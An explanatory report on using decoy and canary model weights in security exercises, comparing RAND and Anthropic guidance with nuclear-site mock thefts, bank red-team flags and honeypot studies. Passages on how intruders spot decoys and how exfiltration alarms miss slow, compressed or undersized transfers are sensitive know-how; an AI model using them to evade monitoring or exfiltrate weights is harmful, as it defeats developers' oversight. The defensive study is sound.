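# Decoy and Canary Model Weights as Targets in Security Exercises

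## What decoy weights are and what a security exercise needs from them

Decoy model weights are files that look like the trained parameters of a valuable AI model but are fake, harmless or of little value. A security team can plant them where an intruder might look and wait for an alert. The team can also have its own testers try to steal the decoys, which shows whether a thief could steal a model but puts no real one at risk. The idea comes from older deception methods in computer security, especially the honeypot. *OllamaDrama* (2026), a study of attacks on exposed AI servers, defines a honeypot as a fake server that imitates a real device to lure and trap attackers.

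Two related terms apply to data instead of machines. A honeytoken is a planted piece of data with no legitimate use, such as a password that opens nothing, so that any use of it suggests an intruder. A canary file is a honeytoken in the form of a file, and it raises an alert when someone reads, copies or opens it. ("Canary" also names the marker strings that benchmark makers put into test data so that developers can spot that data in training sets, which is a different thing.)

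### Weights, checkpoints and why thieves want them

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training, and they determine nearly everything it can do. A checkpoint is a saved file or set of files containing the weights, and anyone who has it can run the model on their own machines. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warns in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that a thief who runs the model elsewhere escapes the company's monitoring and safeguards and can keep querying it for as long as they like.

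*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research organisation RAND, drew on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. It compares the cost of training a model with the cost of running one. Training GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years and a reported $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million to train. RAND estimated at the time that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). Besides the computing power to run stolen weights, a thief needs only the model's architecture, meaning its layout before training, and RAND notes that the structure of the weights might reveal it. A fake checkpoint that faithfully copies the structure of the real one could therefore give a genuine intruder useful information about the architecture.

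### Who takes part in an exercise, and what they may not touch

A red team is the group of people or AI agents that plays the attacker in an authorised test. Exercise controllers are the few people who know that a test is running and which of its targets are substitutes. The staff who watch the alarms should not know, because they are part of what is being tested.

The obvious way to learn whether someone could steal a model's weights is to let a red team try to take the real ones, but if the team succeeds, there is another copy on a tester's machine, outside the developer's protections. RAND warns that a system can be secure in every other respect and still lose its weights through a less secure extra copy. A leak is also permanent. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports about models from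 Meta and Mistral.

The rules that protect weights also hinder security exercises. RAND grades defences in five security levels, each including those below it.

| Level | Attackers the defences should stop | Tests and decoys that RAND lists |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Internal review at least once a year |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Outside review and penetration test |
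| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Elite outside red team with employee credentials; honeypots |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Attempts to get data out of the weights' own servers; heavily monitored honeypots |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Active search for unknown vulnerabilities |

RAND asks outside red teams to attack weights that they must not obtain. At SL3, it wants the team to have generous funding, the system's design and code, and generally any access it requests that would let it test a different part of the system. It also wants the team to pay special attention to the interface through which staff reach the weights. But at SL3 even authorised staff have no direct read access to any copy, and setting up a new full copy requires approval from several people, including a key executive. At SL4, third parties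 may never have access to the weights or to the protected setup that holds them.

RAND does not say how to resolve this, but two of its SL4 measures suggest an answer. In one, a team starts on the server that stores the weights and looks for ways to get information out. In the other, which some practitioners call blue-dye testing, the defenders put software inside the protected setup that keeps trying to copy itself and contact an address on the internet. Neither requires the weights themselves to leave. A few kilobytes of harmless data arriving outside would prove that a hole exists, but not that a terabyte could follow through it unnoticed. A decoy checkpoint could be used to test whether it could.

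### Alarm, substitute target, marked copy

People use decoys as alarms, substitute targets and marked copies. An alarm is a file that no honest user should ever touch, and it is useful to the extent that it stays silent until an intruder arrives. NVIDIA has built a model file of this kind that reports when someone loads it. A substitute target is a file that testers are told to steal instead of the real weights. It works best when the route to it closely matches the route to the real weights. A marked copy carries a hidden watermark that lets the owner recognise it if it later turns up in someone else's possession.

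RAND's example of a honeypot shows why one file rarely serves all these purposes. It is a fake copy of the weights on an improperly secured server that no employee has access to, with an alert if anyone accesses the files. This is a nearly ideal alarm because there are no legitimate users to set it off. But it is a poor target for a red team, because real weights at SL3 are stored in a small number of centrally managed places, behind software designed to make copying hard. Testers who steal the fake have faced none of those defences.

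If the team then moves the fake into the real store, beside the real checkpoint, the test becomes much more realistic but the alarm becomes less reliable. Backup jobs will read the file, as will the searches for stray copies that RAND recommends from SL2 upwards. Security staff must either sort through the resulting alerts or exempt the routine jobs, which an intruder could then imitate to avoid detection.

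A file that holds only filler is not a useful marked copy in either placement. Nobody can run it, so it will never turn up behind a chatbot where the owner could recognise it. A watermarked working copy of the real model would serve that purpose well, but it is a very poor choice to give a tester, because the watermark does not stop people from using the model. One compromise would be a marked copy of a model whose weights are already public. RAND sees no value in securing individual copies of such models, so losing one does little harm. The drawback is that a thief can compare the file with the public original.

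### Two questions to ask of any decoy

How much an exercise with a decoy measures depends on whether and when the attacker can tell the decoy from the real item, and on whether taking the decoy involves the same permissions, systems and alarms as taking the real one.

On the first question, when an intruder recognizes the decoy matters as much as whether they do. If a file's name, location, or lack of protection makes the intruder suspicious before they touch anything, the alarm never sounds. If they discover the fake only after copying it and trying to run it, the alarm has already gone off, and the only remaining loss is that the thief now knows the company plants fakes and will look harder next time. In a red-team exercise, controllers can tell the testers that the target is a substitute, but they then need to know whether this leads testers to take risks a real thief would avoid or skip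 precautions a real thief would take.

Defenders can also recognize a decoy. If responders can tell from a file's label that it belongs to an exercise, a quick response is weak evidence of how they would react to a real theft.

The second question is about the route the weights take out, and file size shows why it matters. For researchers who need to run their own code on the weights, RAND suggests a quota of one gigabyte of output a month, at a time when some leading models already took up a terabyte or more. At that rate, one account would need a thousand months, or over 80 years, to leak a terabyte. RAND's example of a hard cap on the number of such accounts is 50, which would need 20 months if they acted together. RAND adds that compressed or partial copies may still be useful, and advises defenders to assume that the effective size is at least ten times smaller than the file. Even then,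 a single account would take more than eight years. A one-gigabyte decoy, however, would fit within one account's quota for a single month. The red team could report a successful theft without having tested the limit that does most to protect the real model.

The decoy's location has the same effect. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for the highest of RAND's security levels. They would confine every system with direct access to the most sensitive weights to a "weight enclave", an isolated part of a network that already has no outside connections. Only tested and signed code may run there, and a physical cap on outgoing bandwidth should prevent theft even if the other measures fail. Only a decoy inside the enclave would test any of these measures, and it would test many of them. To install it under such strict rules, the exercise's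 controllers would presumably need help from the people who run the enclave, who would then know about the exercise.

A convincing fake on the wrong server would fool a thief but test none of the real controls. A terabyte of random numbers with "test target" in its name, protected by the same controls as the real checkpoint, would fool nobody who looked at it, but it would still show whether a terabyte can be stolen. For an exercise, a route that bypasses the real controls is usually the more serious fault, because controllers can tell testers to treat an obvious fake as real, but instructions can't make up for controls the testers never encountered.

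### What RAND and Anthropic have published about decoys

RAND recommends decoys. Its SL3 measures include "placement of effective honeypots", with a fake copy of the weights as the example, and its SL4 measures include heavily monitored honeypots. RAND argues that no system is completely secure, so a trap raises the chance of noticing an intruder before the harm becomes irreversible. It adds that most employees should not know which honeypots are in use. But the SL3 entry ends by noting that honeypots are controversial and that "many experts believe them to be ineffective", without giving those experts' reasons. This suggests that RAND's interviewees disagreed about the recommendation.

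Anthropic has mentioned deception in several public documents. In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to how dangerous a model's abilities are, Anthropic (2023) wrote that "effective honeypots should be set up to detect attacks". This is part of the commitments for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a tier of protection aimed mainly at non-state attackers. Anthropic based those commitments on the RAND study, which was then unpublished, so the two endorsements are not independent.

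The most specific statement came in October 2024, when Anthropic published a non-binding outline of its planned ASL-3 safeguards. The company intended to set traps, "including fake model weights", mainly to detect intruders with few false alarms, but also to learn how attackers work by making the deception realistic enough to fool them. The outline lists red teaming separately and does not connect it with the fake weights.

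Later wording was more general. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025, mentioned "laying traps for potential attackers" and expected the company's monitoring to include "intruder deception techniques". The ASL-3 report of the same month described measures already in place. Anthropic listed "deception technology such as honeypots" among its monitoring measures, but did not say whether any of them contained fake weights. The report also described red-team exercises and simulated attacks by outside specialists, but not what the attackers were supposed to take. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and version 3.4 took effect in July 2026.

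Recent research on decoys for AI systems mostly concerns problems other than the theft of model weights. *InferD* (2026) presents a honeypot that imitates the servers on which companies run models, but it deliberately has no real model behind it, so there is no checkpoint to steal. *Let Them Steal* (2026) reviews honeypot defences within machine learning, but it deals with theft by extraction, in which an attacker sends a model many questions and trains an imitation on the answers. One of the defences it covers, HoneypotNet, adds hidden layers that become active only in the extracted copy, so the owner can detect the copying afterwards, which makes it more like a marked copy than an alarm. An extraction attack goes through the service that customers use and leaves the checkpoint where it is, so we can learn little from these results about someone who breaks in to copy the file.

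No frontier developer is known to have published an account of an exercise in which testers tried to steal decoy weights, but a developer could run such exercises regularly and have reason not to publish them. A decoy is much less useful once intruders know what to look for, and RAND advises developers at SL4 to treat details of their weight security as sensitive.

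## Substitute targets in tests of nuclear sites and banks

Like AI developers, nuclear weapons laboratories and large banks need to know whether a capable attacker could reach their most valuable assets, but they can't let testers take plutonium or customers' money. American nuclear sites use a stand-in object, which mock attackers try to reach or carry away. European banks let testers into their real systems and agree beforehand on an act that will prove the testers could have done serious harm.

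### Mock plutonium at Livermore

The US Department of Energy tests the guards at its nuclear sites with force-on-force exercises, in which a team playing terrorists attacks and the guards try to stop it. One of the best documented took place in late April 2008 at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. The attackers targeted the Superblock, a group of buildings that held roughly 2,000 pounds of plutonium and weapons-grade uranium. Adam Zagorin reported in TIME magazine (*Security Flaws Exposed at Nuke Lab*, 2008) that the attackers quickly overpowered the defences and reached their objective, a "mock payload" of nuclear material.

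Accounts differ on what happened next. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, wanted nuclear material removed from Livermore. According to POGO's *Livermore Mock Terrorists Exercise Ends in Debacle* (2008), the attackers gained access to the simulated material. POGO's *Transforming US Strategic Posture and Weapons Complex* (2009) claimed that they had stolen it and shown that they could easily have assembled a crude nuclear bomb on the spot. George Lobsenz, writing in the trade publication *Defense Daily*, found some sources who said the attackers had gained control of the simulated material and others who denied it. The evidence that they reached the material is fairly good, but the claim that they stole it rests mainly on POGO.

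Officials mostly objected that the test was unfair. Some told The Washington Times (2008) that the attackers had started inside the perimeter fences, with inside knowledge and access that real terrorists would be very unlikely to have. The guards could not fire freely inside the area, and a hydraulic fault disabled their truck-mounted Gatling gun. In Physics Today's *DOE officials detail security concerns at labs*, the laboratory's director said safety rules had kept the guards from using smoke or climbing ladders to the Superblock's roof. Critics quoted by Zagorin thought such exercises were too easy on the guards, who always knew about them in advance.

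None of these complaints was about the payload being fake. Neither TIME nor The Washington Times describes its weight, shape or composition, and those details hardly mattered for this test. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2009), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, explains that Livermore's guards had to neutralise anyone who obtained the material. Once the attackers reached the payload, the guards had failed, whatever it contained. Organisers could use timing in place of much of the rest of the attack. In exercises of this kind, according to Zagorin, they judge whether the attackers could have built a bomb by timing how long they hold their ground.

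GAO found that the people running the exercise did not pass on critical information about simulated events, such as explosions, and that this might have changed the outcome. Guards can respond to a simulated explosion only if someone tells them about it. A simulated theft has the same weakness, because everyone has to treat a worthless object as if it were dangerous.

The mock payload also left at least one important safeguard untested. The department's inspectors gave the guards the lowest possible rating and listed 13 faults, but they found none in the laboratory's control and accounting of nuclear material, which they assessed separately. Both results can be correct, because stealing a fake leaves the real stock complete and a stock count would show nothing missing.

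### A garden cart at Los Alamos

The target's weight did matter in an earlier test, in 1997, when a US Army Special Forces unit attacked Technical Area 18 at Los Alamos, New Mexico, a canyon site that held tons of plutonium and enriched uranium. According to POGO's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, mock thieves normally took an amount that would fit in rucksacks. This time they had to take more uranium than a person can carry, so the commandos bought a garden cart at a Home Depot. Their snipers "killed" the first guards to arrive, who were the commanders, and the team loaded the cart and left. Months of guard training and dozens of computer simulations had suggested that the defenders would win.

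POGO writes that the team loaded "nuclear materials", but the newspaper called the target a "simulated objective". It is unclear what was on the cart, though it is very unlikely that anyone let the commandos take real weapons-grade uranium. The Department of Energy argued that the attack was unfair, but according to the Journal, officials did not challenge a participant's account of how the attackers had picked off the guards. In 2002, after the congressman Edward Markey had cited mock attacks on the laboratories, the nuclear security chief John Gordon called Markey's claims unfounded and based on outdated data (Daily Bruin, 2002).

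The commandos had to work out how to move a heavy load because they were required to take a set quantity. If they had only needed to take a token marked "uranium", they could have carried it out in a pocket, and the exercise would not have shown whether thieves could remove the real quantity. Similarly, an exercise with an undersized decoy checkpoint does not show whether thieves could get a full-sized one out.

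Rules about how the attackers leave can also distort a result. At Rocky Flats, a former weapons plant near Denver, Navy SEALs got in through the perimeter fence, "stole" plutonium and escaped the same way. Whistleblowers told POGO that the plant's managers then changed the rules for the next two tests. The SEALs could no longer leave through the hole they had made, and had to climb a guard tower and lower the plutonium over the fence by rope. The guards won both tests, but POGO points out that real thieves could have thrown the plutonium over the fence.

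### Why exit detectors need their own test sources

The mock attackers in these exercises were prepared to shoot their way to the material. A dishonest employee would more likely hide a little plutonium under their clothes and walk out past a radiation monitor. An inert substitute cannot test that monitor because it emits no radiation.

The method for testing one is in NRC's *Special Nuclear Material Doorway Monitors* (2015), guidance from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian nuclear facilities. A doorway monitor counts the gamma rays and neutrons that reach it while a person stands in the doorway, and compares the count with the recent average for the empty doorway. It sounds an alarm when

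$$G > B + n\sqrt{B}$$

where *B* is the average background count, *G* is the count with the person present, and *n* is a multiplier, usually between 4 and 10. The square root of *B* is the typical random variation in the background. If the background is 400 counts, that variation is 20, so the alarm sounds above 480 counts when *n* is 4 and above 600 when *n* is 10. A block of lead adds nothing to the count, however large or heavy it is. Someone could carry out a perfect lead replica of a weapon part and the monitor would stay silent, even if it were working perfectly.

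Operators therefore test the monitor with very small amounts of real radioactive material. The NRC expects a plutonium monitor to detect half a gram of nearly pure plutonium-239 metal inside at least three millimetres of brass. The monitor needs to detect it only half the time, with a false alarm rate below 0.1 percent.

A monitor that detects a half-gram test source only half the time can still catch a thief, who would need far more than half a gram. POGO cites an estimate that a crude bomb takes somewhat less than 50 pounds of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and 50 pounds is about 45,000 half-gram loads. If each trip has a 50% chance of detection, the chance of getting through ten trips undetected is less than one in a thousand. The test source is small because the monitor has to catch someone stealing small amounts over time, and a large source would set off even a badly adjusted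 monitor.

The NRC recommends calibrating monitors at least every three months, with a source that matches the amount, form and type of material they should detect. Staff also do a quick check on every shift, sometimes with a different source. This quick check proves little. ASTM's *Standard Guide for In-Plant Performance Evaluation of Automatic Pedestrian SNM Monitors* (2003), from a body that writes technical standards, warns that daily tests with radioactive sources guarantee only that the alarm circuits are intact. (The NRC guidance still points to this guide for fuller performance tests, although ASTM withdrew its 2012 edition in 2021 without a replacement.)

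ASTM (1999) notes that no other radioactive material, or mixture of them, duplicates the emissions of uranium or plutonium, but it calls materials with similar emissions "alternative test sources". Such a source can be a good substitute even if it looks nothing like a weapon part, because the monitor does not detect shape.

A thief could wrap plutonium in metal to block its radiation, so exits also need metal detectors, and some sites X-ray bags. The Department of Energy's *Physical Security Systems* (2017), a guide for the department's inspectors, describes different test objects for these searches.

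| What inspectors test | What should set it off or show up | Test object |
|---|---|---|
| Metal detector | Moving metal | A disabled weapon, or a piece of shielding |
| X-ray machine | Fine detail, and objects behind other material | A thin wire and a stepped wedge |
| Officer watching the X-ray screen | A shape the X-rays cannot penetrate | A steel box in a briefcase |

The steel box can test officers without containing anything dangerous, because an officer who sees an opaque shape should have the briefcase opened. The wire tests how much detail the machine can pick up, but not whether anyone is paying attention to the screen.

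Inspectors also vary how they move the test object. The detectors respond only to moving metal, so they may miss something that passes through very slowly. In what the Department of Energy calls a kick test, an inspector places the metal at shoe level on one foot and swings that foot through as fast as possible, so that the metal spends less time in the detection zone. Testing only with an object and speed that are easy to detect can make a detector look better than it is.

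Fake explosives at an airport would raise the same issue. An inert block with the density and shape of a real charge could test an X-ray machine and its operator. A chemical trace detector would not detect the block unless someone had added the traces.

### Flags on live bank systems

In banking, the substitute is often an act rather than an object. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) is a common standard for red-team tests on financial firms' live systems. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires many of the most important firms to undergo these tests. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules and mirrors the TIBER-EU method. Testers try to reach "flags", which the regulation defines as key objectives in the computer systems that support a firm's critical or important functions.

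The ECB's *TIBER-EU Scope Specification Document Guidance* (2025) gives two examples of flags for payments between banks, which run over the SWIFT messaging network. For the first, testers must show that they could disrupt the bank's internal SWIFT systems and cause delays or outages. For the second, they must demonstrate a theft of funds by changing the accounts that receive the money.

The bank's exercise controllers (the "control team") draft the flags, sometimes with help from colleagues who know the business. The bank's management body and the public authority overseeing the test approve the document that contains them. The ECB's *TIBER Targeted Threat Intelligence Report Guidance* (2025) recommends that, once the bank has chosen its attack scenarios, it check the flags again with the outside firm that supplied the intelligence on likely attackers. The testers then write the flags into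 an attack plan, which also needs approval. Flags can change during the test only if the head of the control team and the authority's test managers agree, so testers who are stuck cannot swap a hard flag for an easier one on their own.

Under the ECB guidance, the controllers also specify in advance what is under threat for each flag (the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system) and what has to happen for the flag to count as reached. Afterwards the testers report which flags they reached, which attack paths worked or failed, and what help they received. The defenders, who were not told about the test, report which of the testers' steps they detected and supply the log entries. A bank can therefore learn that the testers reached a flag but that its staff detected them on the way, which it could not learn from a list of captured flags alone.

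Controllers can put a flag on a bank's real system without exposing customers, because testers can prove they have access without doing all the harm it would allow. To test whether an intruder could read the customer database, controllers might plant a record for an invented customer and ask the testers to retrieve it. To test whether an intruder could steal money, they might accept a diverted payment between two of the bank's own accounts as proof. In both cases, the testers have to get past the same logins, permissions and logs as a real thief.

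These two arrangements are only examples, and the European Commission does not require flags to be harmless. Its regulation describes testers gaining access to target data agreed in advance, and it lists disclosure of data among the risks of testing live systems. Harmless flags greatly reduce the exposure but don't remove it, because testers may come across real customer records on the way to a flag. The regulation deals with this partly through clean-up rules, which require testers to securely delete any passwords and keys they obtained and to store and dispose of other data securely.

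Opening one invented record does not show that the testers could copy millions of records out of the bank unnoticed.

### Matching decoy weights to each alarm

An AI developer could borrow from both fields. For a bank-style flag, controllers could place a small file containing a random string beside the real checkpoint, with the same permissions, and count the flag as reached when the testers report the string. This would test the access controls well without putting any weights at risk, provided the testers' access stopped at that file. Because the file is small, it would barely test the defenses against moving weights out of the developer's systems. Testing those defenses requires a full-size decoy.

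Both kinds of substitute have the same problem as the lead block. If a decoy leaves the building and no alarm sounds, the alarm may be faulty, or the decoy may lack the property that the alarm measures. Before the exercise, controllers need to check what each alarm responds to. An alarm that reacts when an unfamiliar account reads from a certain folder should react to any file there, including a file of random numbers. But an alarm that searches outgoing traffic for fragments of the real weights would not respond to random numbers, just as a radiation monitor does not respond to lead, so its silence would not show whether it works.

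That second alarm also needs a test source. The defenders could add a harmless pattern to the list of fragments the alarm searches for, then try to send that pattern out. Like the shift check on a radiation monitor, this would show that the alarm is connected and working. To measure its sensitivity, they would have to send smaller and smaller pieces, perhaps compressed or encrypted as a thief might send them.

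The contents of a decoy hardly matter when testing network alarms that respond to the volume of data, but how fast the testers copy it does. Copying out a terabyte in one night might set off every alarm, but the developer would still not know whether they could catch a thief who took a year to copy the same amount.

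## How human intruders responded to planted files and fake machines

A planted file has to fool an intruder at least until the intruder sets off the alarm, unlike the target in a mock attack on a nuclear site, which the attackers know is a stand-in. One of the earliest recorded cases is from Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California. Someone broke into its computers in August 1986, and the astronomer Clifford Stoll spent most of the next year finding out who it was.

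### Stoll's fake missile-defence files

*Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) describes how a laboratory left its systems open so that staff could watch an intruder. They printed the intruder's keystrokes and saw the intruder try to break into about 450 computers and get into more than 30. The intruder searched for words such as "nuclear" and "sdi", short for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme. Staff traced the connections to a German city, but each one was too brief for telephone technicians to find the exact line.

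In 1987 Stoll's team planted fake files to keep the intruder connected. The files, which Spyscape's *Cyber-Sleuth Cliff Stoll* calls the "SDInet" folder, looked like memos about how computers would support SDI research. The team added a mailing list and form letters offering more documents by post from a fictitious secretary. Only the files' owner and the system manager had permission to read them, and an alarm showed who did. The intruder had already gained a system manager's privileges, so could still read the files while honest staff were kept out.

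The intruder came across the files while browsing and spent more than an hour reading them, long enough for the technicians to complete the trace. A few months later, someone in the United States wrote to the invented secretary, asking to join the mailing list and requesting certain classified information. Stoll concluded that what the intruder had read in Germany had reached an American contact, a link the telephone trace could not have revealed.

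This is only one case, but it involved a real, careful intruder with a lot to lose. According to Stoll, the intruder searched staff email for signs of discovery and disconnected on seeing a system manager logged on. Stoll's team discussed the case by telephone and planted a few false emails to reassure the intruder. The team also had months of printouts showing what the intruder wanted, which a defender who plants a decoy in advance will not have.

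A large decoy checkpoint might give defenders more time in the same way. A terabyte takes about 22 hours to copy at 100 megabits per second. Defenders could also adapt the form letters by leaving a note beside the fake checkpoint that names an invented colleague who can supply a missing file. Both ideas are inferences from Stoll's case, and nobody is known to have tried them with model weights.

### The properties of a good decoy

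In *Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents* (2009), Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues credit Stoll with the first use of decoys in computing, and add that a German hacker had been selling secrets to the KGB. They wanted to catch dishonest insiders with automatically generated documents, such as fake tax forms and receipts, and defined seven properties that such a decoy should have.

| Property | What it requires |
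|---|---|
| Believable | An attacker cannot tell the decoy from a genuine document |
| Enticing | The attacker wants it as much as the documents they came for |
| Conspicuous | The attacker can find it easily |
| Detectable | Misusing it sets off an alert, ideally every time |
| Variable | Knowing the earlier decoys does not help the attacker spot the next one |
| Non-interfering | Legitimate users can still reach their real documents |
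| Differentiable | Legitimate users can always tell it from a real document |

They define believability through a test. An attacker gets one decoy and one genuine document, chosen at random, and has to pick the genuine one using only what is in the two documents. For a perfect decoy,

$$\Pr[\text{attacker picks the genuine document}] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

which is no better than tossing a coin. A legitimate user who takes the same test should succeed with probability 1, because otherwise the decoy is not differentiable. Both can be true only if the user knows something that isn't in the documents, such as which folder holds the fakes. An insider who shares that knowledge will pass the test as well. Bowen and colleagues hoped that decoys could work like encryption, where an attacker may know the method and still fail without the key, but they left this as an open problem.

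The more believable and enticing a decoy is, the more likely honest staff are to mistake it for a real document. At an AI developer, an engineer who loaded a fake checkpoint by mistake could waste an expensive computing job. Building an alert into the file helps defenders detect an intruder but also gives a careful attacker something to look for.

Bowen and colleagues suggest that a decoy file's believability may matter less than its other properties, since opening the file to check it may be enough to raise the alarm. Stoll's fake memos had to stay convincing for longer, because an intruder who saw through them after a minute would have hung up before the technicians finished tracing the call.

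In a small trial, the team also filled some computers with genuine personal files under false names, added decoys with titles such as "stolen passwords" and "credit card", and posted the login details on internet forums. Twenty people logged in during the first week, and almost all of them opened decoys among their first few files. Only five set off an alarm, which required using the fake passwords rather than just opening the files. An unknown share of the visitors were probably just curious, but someone tried to copy decoy files to another machine at least twice, which shows that they were thought worth having.

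### Professional attackers in the Tularosa study

Neither Stoll nor Bowen's team could say what their intruders would have done on a system without decoys. The Tularosa study was a controlled experiment, so it allowed that comparison. Its organisers believed it was the largest of its kind with professional red teamers. *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, 2019) describes the design, and *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) reports how far the attackers got.

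The study had 139 participants, and the 2021 analysis covers 123 of them. The other 16 dropped out of the analysis mainly because of data-collection faults in one session and a late start in another. Each person worked alone for a day on their own copy of a simulated company network with 50 real machines. For some participants the organisers added 50 decoys, which answered scans almost exactly as real machines would but rejected every login and every attack. The organisers also told some participants that "there may be deception on the network", whether or not it was true. This gave four groups. (On a second day the participants attacked a new version of the network under changed conditions, but the 2021 results compare the four groups from the first day.)

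The participants played a hacking group that already had a foothold in the network. They had to find valuable targets, vulnerable services and attacks that worked, without jeopardising later operations. The organisers did not hide flags for them to capture, partly because flags could have revealed which machines were fake. Instead, they measured progress from keystrokes, network traffic, screen recordings, decoy alerts and the participants' reports.

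| Group | People analysed | Successful attacks reported, average | People who took valuable files |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, not told | 35 | 8.4 | 9 |
| No decoys, told | 28 | 4.8 | 4 |
| Decoys, not told | 30 | 2.3 | 4 |
| Decoys, told | 30 | 1.9 | 2 |

Participants whose network contained decoys reported fewer successful attacks and aimed commands at an average of 23 real machines, compared with 32 for those without decoys. The difference in successful attacks is statistically significant, but one of the paper's figures must be wrong, because it gives an overall average of 1.4 for the two decoy groups, which is lower than the average for either group.

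The measure closest to weight theft is the number of people who took valuable files, which was 13 of 63 without decoys and 6 of 60 with them. The p-value is 0.055, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, although Ferguson-Walter and colleagues call the result significant in their discussion. They also made many comparisons and left out the non-significant ones for lack of space, so their results just below 0.05 deserve some caution too. In a separate experiment, *The Moonraker Study* (2020), Shade, Rogers and colleagues gave participants a specific exfiltration task on machines that returned false output to certain commands. They also found that the deception was effective at preventing people from completing the task.

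In the Tularosa study, only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for fakes. In the decoy groups, 52% of the commands that contained a machine's address were aimed at decoys, about what random choice would have given, since half the machines were decoys. Although participants generally couldn't tell which machines were fake, they suspected deception more when decoys were present. On a scale of 1 to 5, raters scored participants' belief that there was deception on the network at an average of 3.6 with decoys and 2.2 without.

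Everyone in the decoy groups set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. However, a single packet sent to a decoy was enough to trigger an alert, and anyone who scanned the whole network would have contacted all 50 decoys. A thief who already knows where a developer keeps its weights might never contact a decoy stored elsewhere.

### What the warning changed

Among participants with decoys on their network, those who had received the warning set off their first decoy alert after 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for the rest. They also targeted twice as many decoys in the attack tool that most of them used (3.4 against 1.7). Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warning was so vague that people went looking for the deception. One participant wrote of having "wasted a lot of time looking for the deception". In an earlier pilot study, people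 started more slowly when the organisers had told them specifically to expect decoys.

However, only 11 of the 30 warned participants tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of the 30 who had no warning. The researchers count this as lost progress and see no sign that the warned group was avoiding decoys, because its members kept triggering alerts throughout the day. The alerts are weak evidence, since scanning alone produces thousands of them. The warned participants may have looked at more machines and trusted fewer of them.

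If the same happened with decoy weights, a warning would improve alarms that are triggered when someone lists or reads the file, but weaken alarms that depend on the thief later running the model.

The warning had less effect where there were no decoys. Some people in that group blamed their failures on deception that did not exist, and one described the network as "filled with deception", but the warning alone had no statistically significant effect. The researchers suspect that their simulated network had too few of the ordinary faults that people on a real network could blame on traps. A developer therefore can't rely on rumours of decoy weights as a substitute for actual decoys.

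### How people judge traps on a page

A day-long exercise with more than a hundred professionals is expensive. Kahlhofer, Achleitner and colleagues (2024), in *Honeyquest*, tried a cheaper method, a questionnaire that showed people what an attacker might see, such as a list of files or a web server's response. Participants marked the lines they would exploit and the lines they thought were traps. The 47 participants, 35 security professionals and 12 players of hacking competitions, gave 3,669 answers and took a median of 19 seconds over each. (*Rouxii* (2026) has since adapted the questionnaire for an AI attacker.)

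| What the page contained | What participants did | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| A trap | Marked it as something to exploit | 37% |
| A trap | Recognised it as a trap | 15% |
| A real weakness | Marked it as something to exploit | 44% |
| Neither | Marked something as a trap | 9% |
| Neither | Marked something as exploitable | 44% |

People fell for traps more than twice as often as they recognised them. But they were also keen to attack things that were neither traps nor known weaknesses, so the 37% figure is weaker evidence of the traps' appeal than it first seems. Some participants said afterwards that they thought it better to mark too much than too little. Wrong marks on the questionnaire carried no penalty, whereas a real intruder who attacked too much would risk discovery.

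File names strongly affected how people responded. "passwords.txt" tempted people in 46% of answers, but they marked it as a trap in 49%. Names containing "backup" or "config" drew less suspicion than names containing "key" or "password". In Bowen's terms, making a file too enticing can make it less believable. Across all the file lists, people marked ".bash_history", an ordinary log of past commands, as something to exploit 151 times and never as a trap. This suggests that a decoy checkpoint should look like a routine file from the developer's own work, with a dull name that follows the usual pattern.

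The traps also drew attention away from real weaknesses. Kahlhofer and colleagues showed people the same page with and without an added trap, which gave 216 pairs of answers. Participants marked the real weakness in 87 answers without the trap and in 68 with it, a fall of 22%. The result is significant for the five kinds of trap combined, but for only two of them individually. This effect helps a company that wants to protect its weights, but in an exercise, stray decoys could leave testers less time to find the weaknesses they were hired to find.

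Kahlhofer and colleagues also revisited an older experiment by Neil Rowe and colleagues, similar to Bowen's coin-toss test. Rowe's team showed 14 people pairs of file listings, one real and one fake, and they chose the real one 53.6% of the time. In Honeyquest, people marked traps in 26% of answers to the fake listing and 11% of those to the real one, but with fewer than 50 answers to the fake listing, the margins of error overlap. The fakes were fairly convincing at a glance, but this is little evidence of how well they would fool an attacker with time to open the files.

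### From hired testers to weight thieves

The intruders in these studies saw memos, passwords, file names and simulated computers, not model checkpoints, and most of their decisions depended on what they could see before looking inside. A thief who finds a list of checkpoints would probably start the same way, by judging names, locations and permissions, so the findings about names and warnings are the most likely to carry over. The Tularosa results on lost progress are less likely to, because decoys made up half the network there. One fake checkpoint beside one real one would slow a thief much less, and a thief with enough bandwidth could take both.

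Hired testers also differ from spies in ways that affect the results. Even the Tularosa participants who received no warning knew from their contracts that the event would measure how well defensive software worked. Touching a decoy had no real consequences for them, so some could look for the deception out of curiosity. A spy who suspects a trap may leave, because an alarm could expose the whole operation. An exercise may therefore overstate how often a suspicious intruder would set off an alarm.

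Spies also have more time than the Tularosa participants, who had one day per network. More than half of those participants reported that their usual engagements last a week or more. Stoll's intruder once created an account on another computer and waited six months before using it. An intruder that patient could watch which files staff use and ignore the ones nobody opens, so decoys that fooled professionals for a day might not fool a spy.

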